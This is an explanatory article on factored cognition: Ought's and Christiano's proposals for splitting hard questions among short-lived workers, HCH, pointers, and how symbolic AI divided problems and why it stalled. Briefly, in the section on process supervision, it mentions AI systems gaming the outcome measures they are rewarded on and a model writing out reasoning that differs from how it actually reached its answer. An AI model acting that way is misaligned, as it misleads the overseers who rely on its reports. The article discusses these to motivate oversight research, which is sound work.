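# Factored cognition: splitting hard questions into small delegated tasks, and what the splitting costs

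## What factored cognition is

Factored cognition is the idea that people or machines can solve a hard problem by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks and giving each task to a worker who sees nothing else. The term also refers to the research question of whether this is possible. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, began working on the question in 2018 and introduced most of the vocabulary, drawing heavily on proposals by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). Splitting problems is a much older technique, and was common in symbolic AI, the early tradition in which people wrote the rules and search procedures by hand. Ought described itself as trying to succeed where that tradition had failed.

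Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer. You can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, which is enough to answer many questions, but not to explain what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken if you have never heard of that area of physics. Now you can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and has 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. You could get a lot further with these 100 assistants. The thought experiment then gives each assistant 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

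None of the assistants starts out knowing more physics than you do or has longer to learn it, so anything the group can do that you can't must come from the decomposition, meaning how you split the question and combine the answers. Ought calls the first step, you plus 100 assistants, a one-step amplification. With no limit on the number of copies, the arrangement becomes HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

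### The worker as a function

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* restates the problem as one of algorithm design, using ordinary people because fast copies of people don't exist. A worker, H, sits at a terminal, receives a piece of text, and has 15 minutes to type an answer. If H doesn't answer in time, the terminal returns "timeout". Either way, H then leaves and never comes back. Since H carries nothing over from one task to the next, Ought treats H as a function from text to text.

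The other part is an algorithm, f(x, n), which takes a task x and a number n, does any ordinary computing it needs, calls H at most n times, and returns a solution. The simplest version, f(x, n) = H(x), gives the whole task to one worker and returns the reply, so it solves exactly the problems that one person can solve in 15 minutes. Ought had bigger tasks in mind, such as working out how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. H can handle smaller tasks, such as judging whether two sentences imply a third, or finding one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. The question is whether some f can combine thousands of these small judgements into sound investment advice that keeps improving as n increases.

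Ought makes three simplifying assumptions to get the question into this form. Workers are well motivated, so nobody has to design incentives. Each worker is available only for a short time. And all workers have the same background knowledge as H, who majored in computer science and has no other special expertise. Real workers are plainly not like this, and the assumptions about motivation and knowledge make the problem easier than it is for a real organisation. The time limit makes it harder. Someone with two weeks could learn the subject, but when each worker has only 15 minutes, any learning has to happen in the text they pass to one another. Ought imposes the limit because it wants to later train a machine to imitate H, and a model can learn from a short task with all its inputs written down. The other two assumptions also look less strange when the workers are copies of one model.

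### Working through 351 × 5019

A workspace is everything a worker can see: the question, any notes so far, and the sub-questions already asked, with their answers. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a write-up from March 2018, shows how one workspace fills up. The top worker at first sees only the question "What is 351 * 5019?" She splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and asks "What is 300 * 5019?" The answer, 1,505,700, appears under the question. She asks "What is 50 * 5019?" and gets 250,950. The remaining piece, 1 × 5019, is just 5,019, so she doesn't delegate it. Her last sub-question is "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?", and she sends the answer, 1,761,669, as her reply.

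Every sub-question opened a new workspace for a separate instance of H. The worker who multiplied 300 by 5019 did not know that the larger problem involved 351. The worker who did the addition saw three numbers and could not tell that they came from a multiplication. The top worker saw the answers but not how the others had reached them. Any of these workers could have asked sub-questions of their own, which would have formed a deeper tree of workspaces with the original question at its root.

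Each workspace has a budget, the number of further worker calls it may make, which keeps the tree finite. When a worker asks a sub-question, she sets the most of her budget that it may use. The answer comes back with the amount actually used, which is subtracted from her budget. Ought gives no budget figures for the multiplication example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose f may make up to 11 calls, and the worker on 300 × 5019 asks someone else for 3 × 5019 and then adds two zeros.

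| Question in the workspace | Sub-questions asked from it | Reply | Calls allowed, including its own worker | Calls used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019; 50 × 5019; the sum | 1,761,669 | 11 | 5 |
| 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 | 1,505,700 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 × 5019 | none | 250,950 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 | none | 1,761,669 | 2 | 1 |

The top worker set aside nine calls for her three sub-questions and got five back. Nobody could see the state of the whole tree, but they didn't need to in order to keep it within its limit.

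In the thought experiment the copies answer instantly, but real people take time. If the top worker's clock runs while she waits, the entire tree has to finish inside her 15 minutes. Pausing her clock lets her keep thinking while it is stopped, which brings back the long stretch of thought that the scheme was meant to exclude. Ought prefers to pause the clock and also change the person: one worker uses the workspace up to the first sub-question, and another takes over when the answer arrives. Anything the first worker thought but didn't write down is lost. Ought judged this probably acceptable, provided that workers can leave notes.

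Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, took this further in a talk in April and May 2018. In Ought's version, a worker looks at a frozen copy of a workspace and chooses a single action: reply, edit the notes, or ask a sub-question. A mechanical rule then produces the next workspaces. Asking a sub-question produces two, the old workspace with the sub-question added and a new one for whoever has to answer it. Repeating this process grows the tree automatically. Because the work is divided so finely, no hidden state builds up over time. Everything that shaped the answer is recorded in some workspace, except what each worker thought during their few minutes on the task.

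### How large the tree gets

Suppose that every worker asks b sub-questions and that the tree goes d levels below the root. There is one worker at the top, b workers on the next level, b² on the one after, and the total is 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. Multiply that sum by b, subtract the original, and everything cancels except the two ends. For any b above 1, the number of calls is therefore

(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

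Ought's multiplication example has b = 3 and d = 1, so it takes (9 − 1)/2 = 4 calls. With two sub-questions per worker, ten levels take 2,047 calls and twenty levels take 2,097,151. The thought experiment has b = 100, so two levels of assistants take 10,101 calls. At 15 minutes each, that is about 2,500 hours, or somewhat over a year of full-time work. A third level raises the total to 1,010,101 calls, or roughly 126 years of full-time work.

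Actual trees are lopsided because the branches for easy sub-questions end early. It's possible to limit a tree's total size, but if a problem needs twenty levels, stopping at ten gives a worse answer or none. Stuhlmüller said a tree that doubles with every step soon becomes intractable. His solution was distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the slow tree's answers so that nobody has to run the whole tree.

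### The same steps in sequence

A tree isn't the only way to use many short-lived workers. They can also work one after another, each leaving notes for the next. Ought writes the three-worker case as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

to be read from the inside out. The first worker gets the task, the information that two calls remain, and an empty starting note. The second gets the task, the number 1 and whatever the first one wrote. The third gets the task, a zero, which means that this is the last chance, and the second worker's notes. For the multiplication, the first note might read "300 × 5019 = 1,505,700, still to do: 51 × 5019".

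Here n steps cost n calls, with no exponential anywhere. The price is that everyone has to read the task and the notes before doing anything, and the notes can never be longer than one person can read and extend in the time available. A thousandth worker has no more room for the accumulated state of the problem than the tenth had. In a tree, the person adding three numbers reads three numbers. Branches can also run at the same time, while a relay can't. (For material too long for any workspace, such as a whole book, Ought adds pointers, short references that a worker can pass on without reading what lies behind them.)

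The two arrangements are easy to combine. If a new person takes over a workspace after every sub-question, each workspace in the tree is a small relay with notes.

### Why anyone would want to work this way

The case for factored cognition rests on its possible use in training machines to answer questions that people can't already answer well. A calculator is better than factored cognition for computing 351 × 5019, and one competent person with a free afternoon is better for most questions.

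Ought starts from two obvious ways to do it, which it admits are straw men. The first is to collect tasks with good solutions and train a model to imitate them, but those solutions are only as good as people can write. The second is to let the model propose solutions and reward those that look good to a judge, but that optimises for looking good. Both methods judge the final result, and Ought later called such systems outcome-based. It contrasted them with process-based systems, in which people understand how the task breaks down and supervise the reasoning steps directly.

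People often trust processes. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of earlier telescopes of its kind to rely on, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. A more everyday example is finding out whether iron supplements would help you. You define the question, search for studies, check whether each one is a randomised trial on people like you with a low risk of bias, discard those that aren't, and combine the rest. Someone can check each step without knowing the true effect of iron on you.

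Ought expected supervising the process to help in two ways. It would work for forecasts over decades and for government policy, where data on outcomes is expensive or doesn't exist. It would also reduce a system's incentive to game the measure of outcomes used to reward it, a problem that gets worse as the system gets more capable.

Another attraction of factored cognition, and the reason the pieces have to be small, is that each piece can be "supervised by individuals who don't know the big picture", as Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) puts it. Anyone can check one workspace, even though no one can read all 10,101. If every step is sound and the steps fit together, the answer at the root could be better than anything a single supervisor could judge directly.

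That second "if" is a big assumption. The taxonomy raises the possibility that every worker acts sensibly on what they see, no step looks like a mistake, and the computation still goes wrong in a way that nobody is in a position to notice. It proposes letting workers ask questions about the tree as a whole. But a tree is far too big for one workspace, so they would have to do that by decomposition too. Ought concedes that this may be circular, because the system might need the ability to answer such questions in order to acquire it. In the talk, Stuhlmüller claimed only that a bad outcome would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, which he called "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point.

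Stuhlmüller, commenting on the forum LessWrong as stuhlmueller in August 2022, argued that written reasoning is useful to a supervisor only if it is complete and actually responsible for the conclusion. Both are more or less guaranteed when the steps don't share the larger context, because a worker who sees only the written sub-answers has nothing else to draw the conclusion from. If one model sees the whole problem and writes out its reasoning for a supervisor to check, it can reach its answer one way and write down another.

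Much of what is now called process supervision lacks this isolation. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on individual steps produced a much more reliable reward model (the model that scores solutions during training) than feedback on final answers, but cautions that it was unknown how far this result would generalize beyond mathematics. *DAIS* (2026) describes splitting a teacher model's written reasoning into sub-questions, usually two to five, and training on those as well. Each sub-question must be answerable locally, but the local context includes the original input. Both papers provide evidence that intermediate steps are worth supervising, but neither tests whether workers who never see the whole problem can solve it.

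Ought also recognised that tuning all the parts of a sensible decomposition together to improve the final result will nearly always raise the measured score. The parts then lose their original meaning, and no one can check them separately any more. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had already outperformed those with hand-designed structure. Ought expected most practical systems to fall between the two. WebGPT, for example, splits question-answering into searching, extracting and summarising, but learns its search strategies from how highly people rate the final answers.

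A reader of the 2018 talk put a sharper objection to Ought. If distillation trains a model only on the tree's top-level questions and answers, the training leaves out the small steps, and training on top-level answers is what the method was meant to avoid. A few experts talking normally could produce such answers with far less effort. The reader granted an exception for questions too hard for any person, where there is no good answer to train on unless somebody divides the work. That seems right, and it makes the case for factored cognition depend mostly on the claim that trees can reach answers people can't reach otherwise.

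### What the term covers

The term "factored cognition" is used loosely. In LessWrong's wiki entry *Factored Cognition*, jacobjacob, Dakara and Ruby call it "an approach to artificial intelligence", and Stuhlmüller's talk could leave the same impression. He later corrected this in a list of things he would do differently. He wrote that factored cognition refers to the research question of whether and how people can break complex cognitive tasks into relatively small pieces that each make sense, and that it is "not an approach to alignment on its own". A positive answer would not settle how to train a trustworthy system from the pieces. It would also matter outside alignment, for instance to anyone building tools for delegating work to other people.

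The question has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is whether a tree of 15-minute workers can match, on essentially all important tasks, a single person who works on a problem for as long as it takes. The stronger form is whether a large enough tree can beat every other systematic way of solving problems. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that the answer to the stronger form is no. A yes would imply that one simple procedure could equal whatever institutions and tools humanity ever develops, and that people who never learn anything for longer than 15 minutes could do any task that now takes a person years of learning. Ought still kept the stronger form as a target because aiming for it might turn up systems that scale well for a while before they hit a limit.

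## How symbolic AI divided problems, and why it stalled

Many symbolic AI systems from the 1950s to the 1980s scaled well for a while and then hit a limit. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, uses the tradition's nickname, Good Old-Fashioned AI, and warns against equating it with the whole field, which also includes neural networks and evolutionary programming. A symbolic program usually held the entire problem in memory, so it had nothing like Ought's forgetful workers. But researchers worked out in some detail when splitting a problem reduces the work of solving it.

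### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. They wanted one method that would work on any subject, given a description of its objects and the operations allowed on them. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the method they chose, means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it.

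GPS has three types of goal, and pursuing one can create another. To transform A into B, it compares the two and sets the goal of reducing a difference between them. To reduce a difference, it consults a table of which operators affect which differences, and sets the goal of applying one. To apply an operator, it checks that the object has the form the operator requires. If it doesn't, the mismatch is a new difference to reduce, and the process repeats one level down.

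The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a run from symbolic logic in which GPS takes sixteen goals to make three changes. It has to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first swaps the two halves to put them in the right order, then has to turn "if not P, then Q" into "Q or P". One rule rewrites statements containing "or", but to use it, GPS would first have to turn the "if" into an "or", which is the problem it was already working on. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than an earlier one. Another rule turns "if not P, then Q" directly into "P or Q", and a final swap gives "Q or P".

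A program that keeps creating subgoals can go round in circles. To prevent this, GPS compares a new goal's difficulty with that of the goals above it and may reject it, whereas Ought's process stops when its budget runs out. In both cases the knowledge comes from elsewhere; for GPS, people supplied the operators, the types of difference and the table connecting them.

### Trees with alternatives

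GPS followed one line of reasoning at a time and backed up when that line failed. James Slagle's program SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator) instead kept all its open subproblems in one tree. Slagle described SAINT in his 1961 MIT doctoral thesis, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, which Marvin Minsky supervised.

Substituting x = sin y turns the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2) into the integral of tan⁴ y. From there you could substitute z = tan y, or z = tan(y/2), or rewrite the tangent as a cotangent. Only one of these needs to work, so the tree has an OR node here. Substituting z = tan y gives the integral of z⁴/(1 + z²), which division splits into the integrals of z², −1 and 1/(1 + z²). You need all three, so this is an AND node. Adding the results gives z³/3 − z + arctan z, which you then translate back into x. A solution is a part of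 the tree that keeps one branch at each OR node and every branch at each AND node.

SAINT first checked whether an integral matched a standard form. If not, it made the changes that are almost always safe, such as taking out a constant or splitting a sum. It tried substitutions that might lead nowhere only after these steps, working next on whichever integral looked simplest. It solved 84 of the 86 problems Slagle gave it, and 54 of the 86 came from MIT's freshman calculus examinations.

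Ought's multiplication tree has only AND nodes, because the top worker chose one way to split 351 and it worked. A tree gets much larger when it also needs OR nodes for alternative splits. A solution two levels deep, with three sub-questions for every question that needs splitting, contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 questions. If there are five ways to make each split, and nobody can tell which will work without trying, the full tree has 1 + 15 + 225 = 241 questions. Each additional level makes the gap much bigger.

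### The arithmetic of subgoals

The case for subgoals is easiest to see with a search for a sequence of moves. If a solution takes d moves and there are b choices at each, trying everything costs about b^d. But suppose you know some positions that the solution passes through, and that they divide it into k equal stretches. You can then search each stretch separately. Each costs b^(d/k), so the total is about

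k × b^(d/k).

If b = 3, d = 18 and k = 3, the search takes 3¹⁸ = 387,420,489 steps without subgoals and 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 with them. Richard Korf analysed such savings in *Planning as Search* (1987). In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, Montgomery and Durfee (1993) credit him and Craig Knoblock with showing that levels of abstraction can reduce an exponential search to a linear one.

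The formula leaves out the work of finding the subgoals. If you set k to 18, it gives a total of only 54, but only if somebody has already written down every position along the way, which amounts to the solution. Montgomery and Durfee include this work. Their planner first solves a simplified problem with k steps, then treats each step as a subproblem to fill in. If solving a problem of length n takes f(n) work, the total is f(k) for the outline plus the work for the k subproblems. When there are as many subproblems as steps in each, this comes to (√n + 1) × f(√n).

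They then add more levels. If each level expands every step into k steps, the total is f(k) × (n − 1)/(k − 1). Since k stays fixed, the cost rises only in proportion to n. For a solution of 64 moves with three choices at each, their formulas give these results:

| Way of searching | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | 3⁶⁴ | about 3.4 × 10³⁰ |
| One outline of 8 steps, then 8 stretches of 8 | 9 × 3⁸ | 59,049 |
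| Three levels, each step becoming 4 | 21 × 3⁴ | 1,701 |
| Three levels, with subproblems solved in parallel (time only) | 3 × 3⁴ | 243 |

The last row resembles a tree of workers. Montgomery and Durfee give each subproblem to a separate agent, so the elapsed time depends on the number of levels. That time grows only with the logarithm of the solution's length, but the number of agents has to grow in proportion to the length. The total work doesn't fall. In their simulation of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the agents together used somewhat more processor time than one agent working alone with the same subgoals, because of the messages and bookkeeping. Most agents were also idle much of the time.

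The analysis makes many assumptions, and the Towers of Hanoi meets all of them. The subproblems must be equal in size, the number of levels must grow with the problem, and the resulting plan must not be much longer than the best one. A planner that gets stuck must also be able to recover within its current subproblem, without changing anything above or beside it. Montgomery and Durfee also tried a delivery task in which robots had to avoid colliding. Grouping the robots into teams still helped, although the task broke many of the assumptions. When they relaxed the assumptions further, the hierarchy only added overhead.

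### When one subgoal undoes another

The assumption about recovery fails most damagingly. Suppose there are three blocks, with C on top of A and B beside them on the table, and you want A on B and B on C. If you start with A on B, you move C away and put A on B, but then you can't put B on C without taking A off again. If you start with B on C, A is at the bottom of a tower, and you have to take B and C off to move it. Each subgoal is easy on its own, but whichever you achieve first, you have to undo it to achieve the other.

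Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls subgoals serializable if you can achieve them one at a time, in some order, without violating an earlier one. GPS needs its subgoals to have this property. Planners from the 1970s handled the blocks problem by detecting conflicts and reordering the steps. Korf pointed out that the conflicts came from the choice of subgoals. If you add one more subgoal, that the bottom block must be on the table, you can build any stack from the bottom up without conflict.

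Rubik's Cube has no such easy fix, because getting the last pieces into place means moving pieces that were already right. The ordinary cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions, and Korf calculated that a brute-force search at a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average.

You might hope to measure progress without fixed subgoals, for instance by counting the pieces in place. Korf tested four such measures on the 2 × 2 × 2 version, which is small enough to work out the exact distance of all 3,674,160 positions from the solution. The average distance is 8.76 moves. For almost every score on every measure, the positions with that score were within 10 per cent of this average. Those that looked closest to solved were actually further away than average. (Korf found much better estimates for the full cube in 1997, using large precomputed tables.)

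His remedy in 1985 was to search in advance for macros, fixed sequences of moves that disturb the finished part of the cube and restore it by the end, with one more piece correct. His program stored them in a table with one column for each subgoal. The number of macros is the sum of the column sizes, while the number of positions is their product, so a small table can cover a very large number of positions. Learning the table took about as long as solving one instance without it. The solutions could be longer than necessary, and the method works only where a sequence's effect on each part of the puzzle can be separated from its effect on the rest.

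A decomposition can also fail because the outline looks fine but nobody can fill in the details. If a plan has ten subproblems, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of having a solution, a planner would need to try about three outlines, on average, to find one that works. At 50 per cent, it would need 1,024. Montgomery and Durfee's analysis excludes this case by assuming that a planner can always refine the outline without going back to change it. If that assumption fails, the amount of search can again grow exponentially, this time with the number of subgoals.

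### Who writes the decomposition?

In most hierarchical planners, a person decided which details to leave out of the outline. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, called this "largely a black art" and noted that a good outline for one problem may be bad for another. For example, a robot that has to move boxes between rooms can leave the doors out of its outline, since it can open them as it goes. But if its task is to close a particular door, planning a route to that door may be the main difficulty.

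Knoblock's program ALPINE chose the levels automatically. It worked out which facts could interfere with one another, then arranged them so that filling in a lower level never disturbed anything settled above it. This took 0.3 to 4.5 seconds per problem in the planning domains he tested, and the planner did about as well as it did with hand-written control rules. The guarantee covers only interference, so the planner might still have no way to fill in an outline.

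In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, by contrast, people write the decompositions. For "travel to Rome", a person might write one method for buying a plane ticket, getting to the airport and flying, and another for going by train. The planner chooses among the methods and breaks tasks down until only basic actions are left. *New Advances in GraphHTN* (Lotem and Nau, 2000) used an AND/OR tree of all possible decompositions to find subproblems that a planner could solve independently.

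In the worst case, planning is hard even with ready-made decompositions. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in *HTN Planning: Complexity and Expressivity* (1994) that no algorithm can always determine whether an HTN problem has a solution, even in a world with finitely many states. Their proof relies on tasks whose steps can interleave. Two tasks can each unfold into endlessly many action sequences, and the planner has to find one sequence from each that fit together. That is as hard as deciding whether two grammars of a certain type have a sentence in common, which mathematicians had already shown to be undecidable. If every subtask must finish before the next one starts, an algorithm can settle the question, although it may need exponential time.

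So the undecidability comes from combining subtasks that affect one another. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, showed that planning with basic actions alone can also be undecidable, depending on what kinds of action the planner may use. These are all worst-case results, and many practical problems are far easier.

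### What symbolic methods achieved

Planners improved greatly once researchers found better ways to estimate the distance to a goal. FF, the most successful automatic planner in the 2000 planning competition, solved an easier version of each problem, in which actions never undo anything, and used the length of that solution to guide its search in the real one. Lipovetzky and Geffner later showed, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, why many standard test problems are manageable. When the goal is a single fact, a simple search can provably solve them in low polynomial time. Most of the difficulty comes from goals that require many facts at once, and the same search can break these goals into a series of smaller ones.

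Programs for solving logical constraints did even better, and are now routinely used to check chip designs and software. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to find out whether the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 could each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² were all the same colour. Their program divided the question into about a million cases, solved them separately in about two days on 800 processor cores, and showed that no such colouring exists. The full proof took up nearly 200 terabytes, too much for anyone to read, but another program could check it. Few examples come closer to the aim of factored cognition, though the problem had an exact definition and the cases didn't depend on one another.

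Expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, also had successes. MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated 65 per cent of its recommendations for meningitis acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Digital Equipment Corporation used another system, XCON, to configure computer orders, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

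### Competing explanations of the stall

None of this led to a program that could reason about any question a person might ask. Ought hopes to succeed where symbolic AI failed. Whether it can depends on why symbolic AI failed, and the main explanations partly contradict one another.

In a 1973 assessment of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed combinatorial explosion. He argued that methods that worked on small problems had failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. His best evidence was that the more successful programs relied heavily on knowledge that people had supplied about one subject. Faster computers help little against exponential growth. With three choices at each move, a machine a thousand times faster can look only about six moves further ahead. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied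 that researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning. They had, and subgoals were one of their main ways of dealing with it, but that doesn't show that they had solved it.

Edward Feigenbaum, who led early work on expert systems at Stanford, agreed that general search was weak and concluded that programs needed more knowledge. The bottleneck was then getting that knowledge out of experts. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tested this in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980) by comparing two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. The rules drawn from interviews with a plant pathologist ranked the correct disease first in about 72 per cent of test cases, while those a program derived from several hundred examples were right more than 97 per cent of the time.

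Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense by hand, shows how much work this approach could take. Lenat started the project in 1984 and estimated two years later that it would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it had some 24.5 million rules and assertions, after more than a thousand person-years, and still couldn't match a person's common sense. Its growth to nearly a hundred times the expected size without being finished suggests that the task was much larger than Lenat had understood, though a defender can say that the project was unfinished, not mistaken.

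The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that much human skill doesn't consist of following rules, so interviewing experts won't uncover rules for it. A strong chess player often sees which part of the board matters before calculating any moves. Experienced drivers can't write instructions that would let a novice drive. Boden cautions that Dreyfus isn't always reliable about what AI had achieved in practice, and a chess program beat him in 1967. MYCIN also shows that stated rules are sometimes enough to match specialists. Dreyfus's account fits best where experts perform well but explain poorly how they do it. It implies that people may not be able to write out such skills, but not that machines can't have them.

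In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a logical description of an action has to include what the action leaves unchanged. A description of painting a block, for example, has to include the fact that the block doesn't move. With 20 actions and 50 facts, you could need up to 1,000 statements, most of them about facts that don't change. Planners avoid this with a convention. In Knoblock's version, each action lists the facts it adds and deletes, and all other facts are assumed to stay the same.

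That works when somebody has already chosen which facts to include. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett used the term "frame problem" for the broader problem of knowing what is relevant. Dennett imagined a robot that pulls a wagon out of a room to rescue its battery, without considering the bomb that is also on the wagon. Its successor tries to consider every consequence, and is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third robot is busy listing things to ignore. This thought experiment doesn't show how often real programs failed for this reason, but it does explain why success in a small, carefully described world was weak evidence about the ordinary one.

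Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a very different explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but that these programs later lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. In his chess example, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In his examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision, hand-built approaches lost mainly to learning, with search also contributing in Go.

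Sutton's account reverses part of Lighthill's, which held that search had failed and that the useful results came from human knowledge. Sutton argued that search and learning were the two methods that kept improving with more computation, and that human knowledge hindered progress. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems still depended on people, who now designed the networks, and that the most successful vision networks had assumptions about images built into them. This is a good objection to the idea that human structure never helps, but a weaker defense of systems in which people have to write most of the content.

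Prices help explain the disagreement. Either people or machines can do the work of fitting a system to the world. In the 1980s, computation was so expensive that paying people was often the better choice, and hand-built systems were among the best available. Computation then became vastly cheaper, while experts did not. The difference matters most in subjects with endless rare exceptions, because each new rule takes human time and covers fewer cases than the last. This would account for Cyc's growing cost and for hand-built vision systems losing to learned ones. It also fits the survival of symbolic solvers in chip verification and mathematics, where people can state the whole problem exactly and leave the search to the machine.

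## What a tree of short-lived workers could compute

The proposals that Christiano and Ought published between 2016 and 2018 imply that limiting each worker to one workspace, which they then forget, doesn't put any computation entirely out of reach, provided that workers can pass on data they haven't read.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano described the idealised tree in *Humans consulting HCH* in January 2016. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as a definition, not as something to build. It was the most precise way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

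The definition is circular. Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply. Then "yes" and "no" are both consistent answers to any yes-or-no question, because the copy would give the same answer as Hugh. Christiano accepted that in such cases there are many possible HCHs, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones. This problem disappears if Hugh answers what he can by himself and otherwise asks only questions smaller than the one he was given, so that every branch ends.

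HCH also depends on who Hugh is and how long he gets, as Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment. Another reader asked Christiano what a version limited to ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries. That tree would have 1,111,111,111 people and do about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that it could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could also use pointers. He added that most people were less optimistic.

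### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a worker sends a question as text, gets an answer as text, and can't contact the answerer again. Strong HCH lets workers send follow-up messages and refer other workers to the same agent.

Suppose you ask a copy of yourself to look for weaknesses in an investment plan, and the copy replies that the second step relies on an optimistic forecast. If you want to know which forecast, strong HCH lets you ask the same copy. In weak HCH you have to ask a new copy, who sees the plan and the first reply only if you include them in your question.

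Ought writes @1 for an agent that has received no messages. If you send it one, you get a reply and a reference, @2, to the agent after that exchange. A second message produces @3. The earlier versions remain available, so you can go back to @2 and ask something else without affecting @3. You can also put @2 in a message to another worker, who can then question it.

You can't save a real person's mental state and restore it later, so Ought would give the saved workspace to a new worker, as it does when a worker has to wait for an answer.

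In Zhu (2018), *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, strong HCH also gives workers a shared external memory that they can read and write. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu thought the memory would help with problems that require a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as designing a rocket when none of the workers knows calculus. The knowledge would build up in the memory while the workers acted rather like ants in a colony. He said he was still confused about the details.

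Christiano and Ought preferred data that nobody can overwrite. With fixed messages, a worker needs only one instruction, to return whatever is most helpful to the agent who asked. If workers could change data that others rely on in distant parts of the tree, they would also need rules about who may change what. (Zhu notes that most people say "HCH" when they mean the weak version, while Christiano by then meant the strong one.)

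### Summarising a book that nobody reads

Plain text severely limits what a tree can work on. You can't ask "Why did the protagonist crash the car in this book?" if the question has to contain the book. You can't give the first worker a list of a million numbers to sort, either. With pointers, the question becomes "Why did the protagonist crash the car in #1?", where #1 stands for the book. A worker can open #1 or put it in a sub-question without opening it.

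Ought suggests storing the book as a linked list, in which each item contains a little text and a pointer to the rest, so opening #1 doesn't reveal the entire book either. Suppose the task is to summarise a 300-page book with one page per item. The first worker opens #1 and sees page 1 and a pointer, #2. She asks for a summary of #2, and the worker who gets that question sees page 2 and another pointer. The worker on page 300 has nothing left to delegate, so he summarises his page and replies. The worker on page 299 combines his summary with her own page, and so on back to page 1, so nobody reads more than one page and one short summary.

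This takes 300 workers, each of whom has to wait for the next. If the pointers instead divide the book into halves, quarters and so on down to single pages, 300 workers summarise a page each and another 299 each combine two summaries. That is about twice the work, but no chain is longer than ten workers, and the branches can run at the same time.

Either summary might be bad. The person reading page 40 doesn't know that a faulty brake mentioned there will matter on page 210, and may leave it out. But the pointer still leads to the original text, so someone can later ask which pages mention the car. Replies can contain pointers too, so a worker can return an essay much longer than anyone could write in 15 minutes. By July 2018, Ought had released Mosaic, a web app for creating and editing question trees with pointers.

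### One step of a Turing machine each

Ought points out that recursion and pointers are computationally universal, as are iteration and pointers. This means that the workers could run any program a computer can, given enough workers and time. They could do this by acting out a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits over one cell. A short table of rules determines what the machine writes and which way the head moves, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Some Turing machines, known as universal ones, can run any program written on their tape.

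Take a machine that adds one to a binary number. The head starts on the last digit. If it is over a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. Otherwise, it writes 1 and stops. To add one to 1011, which is 11 in ordinary notation, takes three steps:

| Worker | Symbol under the head | Behind the left pointer | Behind the right pointer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 101 | nothing | write 0, move left |
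| Second | 1 | 10 | 0 | write 0, move left |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 00 | write 1, stop |

The tape now reads 1100, which is 12 in binary. Each worker starts with one symbol and two pointers, and doesn't need to know that the workers are doing addition. To move left, she opens just enough of the left pointer to see the next symbol, and makes a new right pointer that begins with the digit she wrote. She then asks another worker to continue. If the number had a million digits, there would be more behind the pointers, but no individual task would be harder.

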